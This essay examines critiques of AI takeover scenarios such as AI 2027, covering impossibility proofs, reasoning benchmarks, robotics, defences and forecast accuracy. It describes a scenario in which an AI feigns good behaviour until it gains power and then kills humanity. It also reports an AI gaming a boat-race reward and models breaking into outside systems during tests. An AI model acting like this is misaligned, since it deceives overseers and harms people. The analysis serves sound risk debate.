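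Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could give it the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this many times and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. Dr. Ingenia's method would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

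They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of attempts to reproduce a single ability, such as language or reasoning. They also argue that engineers couldn't learn the parts of a mind separately and join them together, because a fast way of doing that would be a fast way of learning the whole.

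### Where the proof goes wrong

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof goes wrong when it gives the learning method the Perfect-vs-Chance examples. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but these examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, so the method could fail on them and still work on people. The proof needs a method that learns from any such data, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple rules are too hard to learn from examples.

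Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. Every step works as well as before, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012.

A problem can be intractable in general and still be easy in practice. Suppose someone labels grey images 1 or 0. If the label depends on whether the average brightness is above 128, which is Guerzhoy's example, a program that tries averages will find the rule from a few hundred images. If the person instead encrypts each image with a secret key and uses one digit of the result as the label, the rule is still a short, fast program, but no known method could learn it from examples. A method that learned every short, fast rule would have to break the encryption, so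 the general problem is intractable even though the brightness rule is easy to learn.

Human behaviour is presumably harder to learn than brightness and easier to learn than a cipher. Language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which suggests that it has plenty of learnable structure. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, but it's hard to see how, since that standard is only "slightly better than chance".

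A defender of the proof might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ciphers, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that people can't hold long calculations in their heads, so they use pen and paper. If the examples include the written steps, learning becomes much easier. If they leave out something essential, such as a secret key, then failing to predict the result is weak evidence about intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning a mind is feasible, but his objection removes the theorem as a reason to think it isn't.

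The existence of human minds also raises a difficulty for the theorem. The theorem limits how quickly anyone can find a human-like program, and van Rooij and colleagues allow that the program itself may run fast, as it evidently does in a brain. But evolution found such a program, and every child completes it with a few years of experience, so the limit can't apply to every process that could produce a mind. If it applies only to a learner that starts with no useful assumptions, engineers can build some in, as evolution did. Evolution took a very long time, so this doesn't show that engineers will be quick.

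Other limits apply to brains and machines alike, so they can't show that machines will fall short of people. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that finding the shortest solution in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, is NP-hard. Finding a fairly short solution is easy if there is enough table space. One method is to put every misplaced block on the table, then build the desired stacks. Each misplaced block has to move at least once, and this method moves it at most twice, so the solution is at most twice the shortest length. Neither people nor computers can quickly find the shortest solution to every large puzzle, but a superintelligence only has to do better than people.

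### Are people too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a different argument for impossibility in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They say that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings, and that mathematics can describe such systems only partially. Since computers run mathematical models, they argue, no amount of computing will reproduce the system's behaviour without an adequate model.

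Their formal argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how this can fail. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all possible players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, but the typical player loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners have raised the average to about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of the stake left.

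Machine learning's performance guarantees hold only if the data a system is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that no earlier sample covers, so the guarantees never apply. This is a fair warning about relying on test scores, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. People also have only the past to learn from, and they cope with new situations imperfectly and without a guarantee.

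They also answer the argument that a brain is a physical system and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. They say that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. This is surely right in practice, but *AI 2027* and the Sable story don't involve simulating a brain. Their machines only have to get things done, and a system can do that without reproducing how a person would.

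### What did critics think language models lacked?

A more practical objection is that present methods lack something essential. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, made this case against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had forecast AGI by 2027. Kannegieter thought language models couldn't reason, had no model of the world, would run short of good data and made things up. Kannegieter didn't consider these problems "inherently unsolvable", but thought solving them would take new tools and more than three years.

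Some of the evidence came from arithmetic, where GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy once the numbers had five digits. This suggested that it had memorised common sums without learning the procedure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made the same point in *Math is hard* (2023), about a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records that still got many long multiplications wrong. Marcus wrote that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws in basketball, but not for problems like 47,323 × 19,223, which have only one answer.

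*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study from Apple, tested the reasoning models that came after GPT-4 on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but models began to fail at around eight, which need 255.

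Two details suggested that the models' failures reflected more than ordinary difficulty. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, found a clear mistake in another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models had the right method for the Tower of Hanoi but cut long answers short. When Lawsen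 asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

The length of the answers can't fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens a move, the 64,000 tokens allowed to most models were enough for about 12 disks, but the models failed with well under that number. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. But on solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or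 five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

A small error rate per token may explain much of the Tower of Hanoi result. Lawsen notes that if a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability *p*ᵀ. The eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens. A model would write it out correctly 77% of the time at 99.99% accuracy per token, but only 8% of the time at 99.9%. So a model could have learned the procedure and still nearly always fail to write out every move without an error.

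The models of 2025 were therefore weak at following long procedures exactly. A model that can write and run a program avoids this weakness, both here and in five-digit multiplication. That may not settle whether the network itself understands multiplication, but the AI systems in *AI 2027* spend most of their time writing and running programs.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical research is a harder test because it also requires long chains of exact steps but has no ready-made procedure to follow. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of *k* colours. With enough points, some triangle must have all three sides the same colour, and the AI proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially in *k*. The mathematician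 Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

Gowers called the results "extraordinarily impressive" but didn't think AI was better than all humans at every part of mathematics. If it were, he reasoned, its speed would have produced a flood of results. He also noted that, of the most famous problems AI had solved by then, it had solved nearly all by finding a counterexample, an object that disproves a general claim, although it could also prove difficult statements. He expected his remarks to date quickly. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. In November, the Xena Project, a group that writes mathematics in computer-checkable form, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proofs a computer could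 check.

A computer can check a proof because mathematicians define one as a list of statements. Each statement must be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones of the form "A" and "A implies B". *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces this version of the definition to David Hilbert. The checking program goes down the list and rejects the proof if any step fails.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't reason, at least if reasoning means reaching correct conclusions through many dependent steps. They also avoid the common objection that models may have seen the answers to public tests during training, because nobody had solved these problems before. Landgrebe and Smith raise this objection and cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. OpenAI had found that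 models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. It also found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, including tests that made models look worse by rejecting correct answers.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled on whether the process inside the model deserves the name "reasoning." The answer makes little difference to the scenarios, because an AI that finds better algorithms speeds up AI research whatever we call its method.

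Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), written the day after the October release, that OpenAI had said almost nothing about its method or how often it failed. The failure rate can now be roughly estimated, because Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, which is remarkable for research mathematics, but it made no reported progress on the rest.

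### A model of the world, and other gaps

In 2024 Kannegieter cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the training data. The best AI score at the time was 43%, against a human average of 84%. Kannegieter also doubted earlier evidence that language models contain a model of the world. Researchers had recovered a map from a model's internal numbers, with cities on or near the right continents. Critics answered that simple word statistics would produce much the same map, since people mention Dallas and Houston together more often than Dallas and Hamburg.

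The 2026 evidence is harder to explain that way. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series, puts a model in unfamiliar environments whose rules it has to work out, because word statistics can't supply them. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the test, or 99% with different software connecting it to the test, and beat human performance on 96% of the levels. The model kept compact notes on the objects and on what each control did, then used them to plan.

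Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" and now accepts that at least one AI system builds such models. No one outside OpenAI, including Marcus, knows how robust that ability is.

Language models' tendency to make things up is harder to fix. Kannegieter quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling it "an inherent feature" of the models, and argued that an AI doing research would soon be useless if it built on its own inventions. In mathematics, the problem can be managed by catching errors, but some still get through. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for outages at Amazon in March 2026, though they concede that language models are very effective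 in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

Kannegieter's worry about data is also unresolved. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out around 2028, which is still in the future, and Kannegieter added that much expertise was never written down. A computer can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and check the answers, but it can't do this for a master chef's unwritten knowledge.

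Critics also object that models don't learn after training. Their weights normally stay fixed while people use them, so what a model finds out during a job lasts only as long as the notes it keeps. The October results are little evidence on this point, because a model given one prompt per problem doesn't need to remember earlier work. An employee does, and so would an AI running a long research programme, unless its developers kept retraining it.

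### How far does success in mathematics carry over?

An unreliable system can do more when it has a reliable checker. Suppose an AI solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of its attempts. Given 500 attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, it will succeed at least once 99.3% of the time. Without the checker, it would produce about five good answers and 495 bad ones, and nobody could easily tell them apart.

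OpenAI hasn't said how much its model relied on such checking. Marcus thinks the system could be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of proof-checking software and artificial training data that has "no generality whatsoever" outside mathematics. The ARC-AGI-3 result counts somewhat against the second possibility, but players also find out when they have completed a level of a game. Longer time horizons show progress on longer tasks, though mostly in software, where tests can often catch mistakes.

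Open-ended work seldom has such a clear signal. The mathematician David Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that theorems are only part of mathematics, and quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". No program can check for clarity or understanding. Marcus predicts "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world, but gives no measurements. He does mention ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew in early September 2026, no AI had managed any of them.

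The early steps of *AI 2027* are closer to mathematics than the later ones because their results are easier to check. Programmers can test code, and researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, so an AI can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Choices about which research to pursue are harder to check, and attempts to win the trust of government officials can hardly be checked at all. An AI trying to deceive a government couldn't make 500 attempts and discard the 495 that failed.

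## Would very capable software be enough to cause the catastrophe described?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI that kills humanity releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which quietly infect almost everyone. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. To do this, software would need laboratories, sprayers and drones, as well as robots to keep the power stations running once the people are dead. Many critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that extremely intelligent software is coming, but doubt that it would ever get hold of these things.

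### The missing account of how everyone dies

In September 2026, PBS News Hour reported Jacob Coxon's claim that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gary Marcus answered within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, but says that even if they were, and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person. He has never seen anyone do this well, and he finds even what he considers the best attempt, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, weak. He also complains that people who predict a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

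His complaint concerns the premise that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists this first among three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares state openly. They defend it by arguing that the outcome is easier to predict than the path. That can be true, as when a beginner is sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. But the beginner is sure because champions have beaten many beginners. There is no such record for superintelligences and civilisations, so the defence rests on analogy.

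In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that almost none discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions that an out-of-control AI would depend on. But they searched two journal databases in September 2024, so their sample leaves out *AI 2027*, its supplement on chips, and the books and blog posts that dominate this debate. Their finding is a fair criticism of the journals, but it is weak evidence about the best-known scenarios.

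### Could robots replace people that quickly?

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, calls the assumption that intelligence brings physical power the fallacy of omnipotence in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The university's summary, which Neuroscience News published as *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, explains that an AI would need robots to act for it, a power source and infrastructure to maintain itself, and that a data centre alone provides none of these without people. Mueller concedes that machines can satisfy their instructions while doing the wrong thing, such as an AI in a boat-racing game that scored more points by going in circles than by finishing the race. He thinks programmers can simply fix such faults.

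People can deal with a faulty machine if they notice the fault and still control the machine, but *AI 2027* describes a case where they do neither. The scenario also doesn't depend on a data centre doing everything, because people build the robots, with government support, before the AI turns on people. So Mueller's objection is about how quickly this could happen.

In the story, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If their output then doubled every year, roughly the pace suggested by the story's comparison with car factories, they would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, when the AI decides it no longer needs people. If each robot did the work of four people by never resting, those robots would equal about 130 million workers, compared with more than three billion human workers in the world.

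An AI wouldn't have to replace every human worker, because it has no use for restaurants or schools. It would still need mines, chip factories and power stations, and how few workers could run those is guesswork. The comparison with cars is also generous, since a car factory doesn't make more car factories. The scenario therefore requires production to grow much faster than this, or an economy that runs on very little labour. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, acknowledges in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to critics, that robots and factories face more barriers than other uses of AI. It expects advanced AI to help overcome these by solving technical problems and dealing with bureaucracy. The wartime factory conversions it cites are evidence that industry can change quickly, though not as quickly as the scenario requires.

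### Would defences improve too?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the scenario's ending but not its dates. He points out that even the pessimistic branch has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 are apparently as easy to infect as they are now. If one side gets such powerful technology, he argues, the other side should get some of it too.

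For disease, Buterin suggests cleaner indoor air, tests that let people find out within hours that they have an infection, and stronger immune systems. His rough guess is that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 18, and he gives an overall range of 10 to 20. A disease's *R*₀ is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if that number is below 1. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an *R*₀ of about 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, just enough to stop the disease, as Buterin says. A tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, would lower it only to between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading.

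The tests have to recognise a pathogen that nobody has seen before, and Buterin hopes that constant genetic sequencing of the environment would do this. If the sequencing missed a weapon, the other two measures would cut transmission only sixfold, leaving a disease as contagious as measles with an *R*₀ of 2 to 3. In the standard epidemic model, such a disease would eventually infect between 80% and 94% of the population.

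Buterin's argument doesn't require perfect defences, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. He concedes that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. His medical defences wouldn't stop the mosquito-sized killer drones that *AI 2027* predicts from 2029, or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. He doubts that either could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

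His defences also work only if the AI doesn't already control local police and security forces, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to resist. Buterin admits he is more hopeful about preventing hacking than most security experts. He expects developers to use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it, and cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. *AI 2027* assumes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as people. His better argument is that if these copies can't write secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than the story describes. But they might be able to write secure code and still not do it for us.

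The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a related argument in 2024 in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI). Bostrom had imagined a single superintelligence taking control of the world, much as chess software beats any human player. Lee replied that a human player with her own chess software would be much more evenly matched. He expects many superintelligent systems, because the world has far more computing power than one copy of a model can use efficiently, and companies make money by running separate copies for different customers.

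However, separate copies of one model have all had the same training, so if its aims are wrong, they are probably wrong in every copy. AI Futures Project argues that there is no defence if both the attacker's and the defender's AIs are misaligned, and in its story the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other. It allows in a footnote that defence might work if some AIs were aligned. Buterin and Lee's argument therefore depends on at least one trustworthy system keeping up with the leader. In *AI 2027*, China is only two months behind, but at Agent-4's fifty-fold speed, two months equal about eight years of ordinary research. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets that far ahead, which is why he wants to spread AI capabilities more widely.

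### Why might adoption take decades?

Lee also objects that these stories depend on a single moment that changes everything, like the spider bite that creates Spider-Man. In 2014 Bostrom thought an AI might become superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Lee argues that AI has already begun to improve itself without such a moment. In Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, he counted more than 30 uses of Llama-based models to filter or write training data. Meta still needed many people, and the paper credits 736, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. Lee thinks it is silly to dismiss the scenarios as science fiction, and he expected AI to write most of its successors' code within a few years.

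AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but adds that a continuous exponential curve can still be very steep. One of Lee's readers argued, more usefully, that self-improvement takes over only once the last human bottlenecks disappear. Meta's growing staff shows that those bottlenecks remained in 2024.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think change will be slow even if AI methods improve very quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as large language models, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new laws or changes to how work is organised.

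Electricity shows why the later stages can take so long. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and then they had to change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

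They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because they can't safely learn by crashing millions of times. A program called AlphaZero, which could safely lose millions of board games as it learned, took only a few hours to play better than any human.

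If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI might be very capable for years before anyone gave it enough power to do much damage. They also argue that a system that misunderstood its orders would fail at minor tasks before anybody trusted it with major ones. That second argument is a good reply to the paperclip story, at least if the machine is too literal-minded to hide what it is doing. It works less well against *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 understands its orders and behaves well until it has power.

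The scenario's authors reply that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with AI companies, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. These figures are evidence of rapid adoption, but they don't show that people are giving AI control, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still in charge of the patient.

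AI Futures Project makes a stronger point when it says that its story requires only AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI, rather than the whole economy. AI companies already use their own models, and few rules stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument about whether AI could gain the means to kill people.

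Other parts of the reply rest on analogy:

- Teenagers learn to drive in months, so the decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect inefficient learning, which could improve. A reader who teaches motorcycling objected that learners may be reusing balance and movement skills that evolution gave them.
- Good passwords stop ordinary criminals but won't stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. This explains why a superintelligent enemy would need different defences, but it assumes that we will have such an enemy.
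- In early 2020, people who extrapolated the spread of Covid were right, and those who trusted that disasters are rare were wrong. The authors mention that the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 came to nothing, so history offers examples for both sides.

The two groups agree on a good deal in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Both think AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. This is partly a matter of definition, since they define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They still disagree about how anyone could build it. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would take long experience in the real world, which would slow it down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think AI companies can build it by automating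 their own research.

They jointly forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's 2026 results made that forecast outdated within a year, at least in mathematics. Mathematics needs no laboratory, however, so these results don't settle how much real-world experience other work requires.

### Acting through people, money and networks

An AI without robots could still use people, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. This is easy to believe on a small scale, because human fraudsters already persuade people they have never met to move money for them, but getting a government to hand over its factories is a much larger task.

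Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and points to exceptionally charismatic people such as Steve Jobs and Ronald Reagan. Those examples show that people vary in persuasiveness, but not how far anyone could surpass the best of them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar prediction about forecasting, and there AI Futures Project has better evidence for its reply. Researchers identified unusually good forecasters from the 1980s onwards, and later found ways of combining forecasts that did better still.

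People may also hand power to AI without being tricked. One of Lee's readers argued that companies and armies run by AI would beat those that wait for human approval. Lee thinks people can delegate the small decisions and keep the large ones, as the passenger in a self-driving taxi does by choosing the destination. Neither offers measurements, and Lee's example leaves out the competition that the reader was worried about. Both camps in Asterisk's joint statement say that current AIs must not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions, which is a sensible rule but would need to be enforced.

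The evidence about computer networks is more direct. Lee wrote that a science chatbot might suggest hacking into someone's data centre, but that nobody would have a reason to give it the power to do so. In 2026, some models were given that power by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, reports that its models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests, because a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Jerry Kaplan discusses such incidents in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) and still rejects the predictions of doom. The incidents show that an AI can cause trouble outside its own data centre without a robot body, though breaking into a company's computers is a long way from running an economy.

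### How much less would mass death require?

Killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. A plague that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave eight million survivors, which Buterin gives as the world's population in the environment where humans evolved. The scenario in *AI 2027* therefore includes drones to kill them. A plague that killed 1% of humanity would kill about 80 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War, and wouldn't require drones or a robot economy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

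Marcus accepts much of this. In a 2023 interview, Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he described people using AI to disrupt financial markets, a government wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. He was unsure that even this would cause extinction. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his warning in October 2026 that AI would lead to deaths. His nuclear example requires only convincing deception and weapons that governments already have, not superintelligence or an AI with its own aims.

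## How have the scenarios and their critics fared against events?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was badly wrong. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. These failures show that leading researchers can misjudge their own field by decades, but they are weak evidence against any particular forecast made today. The chess prediction was wrong only about the date, and neither prediction extended a measured trend that anyone could check a year later.

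*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives numbers for 2025 and 2026.

### How the forecasters graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) scored their own numerical predictions by "pace of progress". A score of 1 means events kept to the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario has AI companies reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at that level in October, six months after publication, or about a third of the predicted pace.

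The overall result was about 0.65, though it depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gave 0.58 to 0.66. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse indicator, even though its numbers were more flattering. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 0.75. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 0.7 to 0.9.

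In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65), arriving in mid-2029, and at 75% it would arrive in late 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even mid-2029 was about a year too early, because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

Individual predictions also varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Faults in the test may explain some of that shortfall. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they were extremely unsure.

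Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, and some of their judgement calls were generous. The scenario said that coding agents would take instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. They didn't think many people used the agents that way, but counted the prediction as right in spirit. Their score for coding time horizons is more troubling. Events had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had shown readers, which contained an error. A reader who had relied on the graph would reasonably use the second figure.

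Johannes Haus, a consultant, also tracks *AI 2027* independently, using 66 testable claims drawn from the scenario. Until a few weeks before December 2026, his tracker showed progress at about 70% of the predicted pace, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review assessment of the scenario. Haus must have made judgement calls too, but the agreement suggests that the self-grading wasn't far off.

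### A curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym had already criticized the graph in 2025. The physicist read the code behind the timelines forecast, the supplement that estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, and thought it "pretty bad".

One of the forecast's two methods extends the 80% time horizon until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set that level at ten years and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, at a month and a half. Both gave roughly 40% probability to a plain exponential, in which every doubling takes equally long, and another 40% to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time is

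4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve fits infinitely many doublings into those 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end. The physicist pointed out that the starting point hardly matters, because on this curve even an AI that could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

The table shows how much the forecast dates depend on the choice of curve. The calculation starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025 and uses 167 working hours for a month and 2,000 for a year. It leaves out the forecasters' assumption that AI speeds up AI research, which would bring all the dates forward.

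| Time per doubling | Horizon in April 2026 | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 minutes | February 2031 | October 2034 |
| 4.5 months | 1.6 hours | January 2029 | May 2031 |
| 3.5 months | 2.7 hours | March 2028 | January 2030 |
| 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | 1.9 hours | September 2027 | May 2028 |

After a year, the last curve is still behind the steady 3.5-month one, but it reaches a ten-year time horizon 20 months sooner and an infinite one eight months after that. The physicist fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's measurements, and they matched almost equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The physicist thought METR was right not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to only 11 data points.

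One reason the forecasters gave for the faster curve was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for people than going from one day to two. The physicist doubted that this held for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a better argument, which is that people also fail more often at longer tasks, so a fixed success rate of 50% or 80% holds AI to a standard that humans don't meet. Measured against human success rates, AI progress looks more like the faster curve, though according to the same post, METR's own measure doesn't yet support that curve very well.

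The physicist's other main complaint was that the write-up didn't match the code. For the forecasters' preferred method, the write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best humans. The simulation never used that curve, because the forecasters entered their own date ranges instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. The physicist at first said the write-up had omitted these ranges, but posted a correction after finding them in one of its tables. The well-known graph didn't come from the model either, and Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

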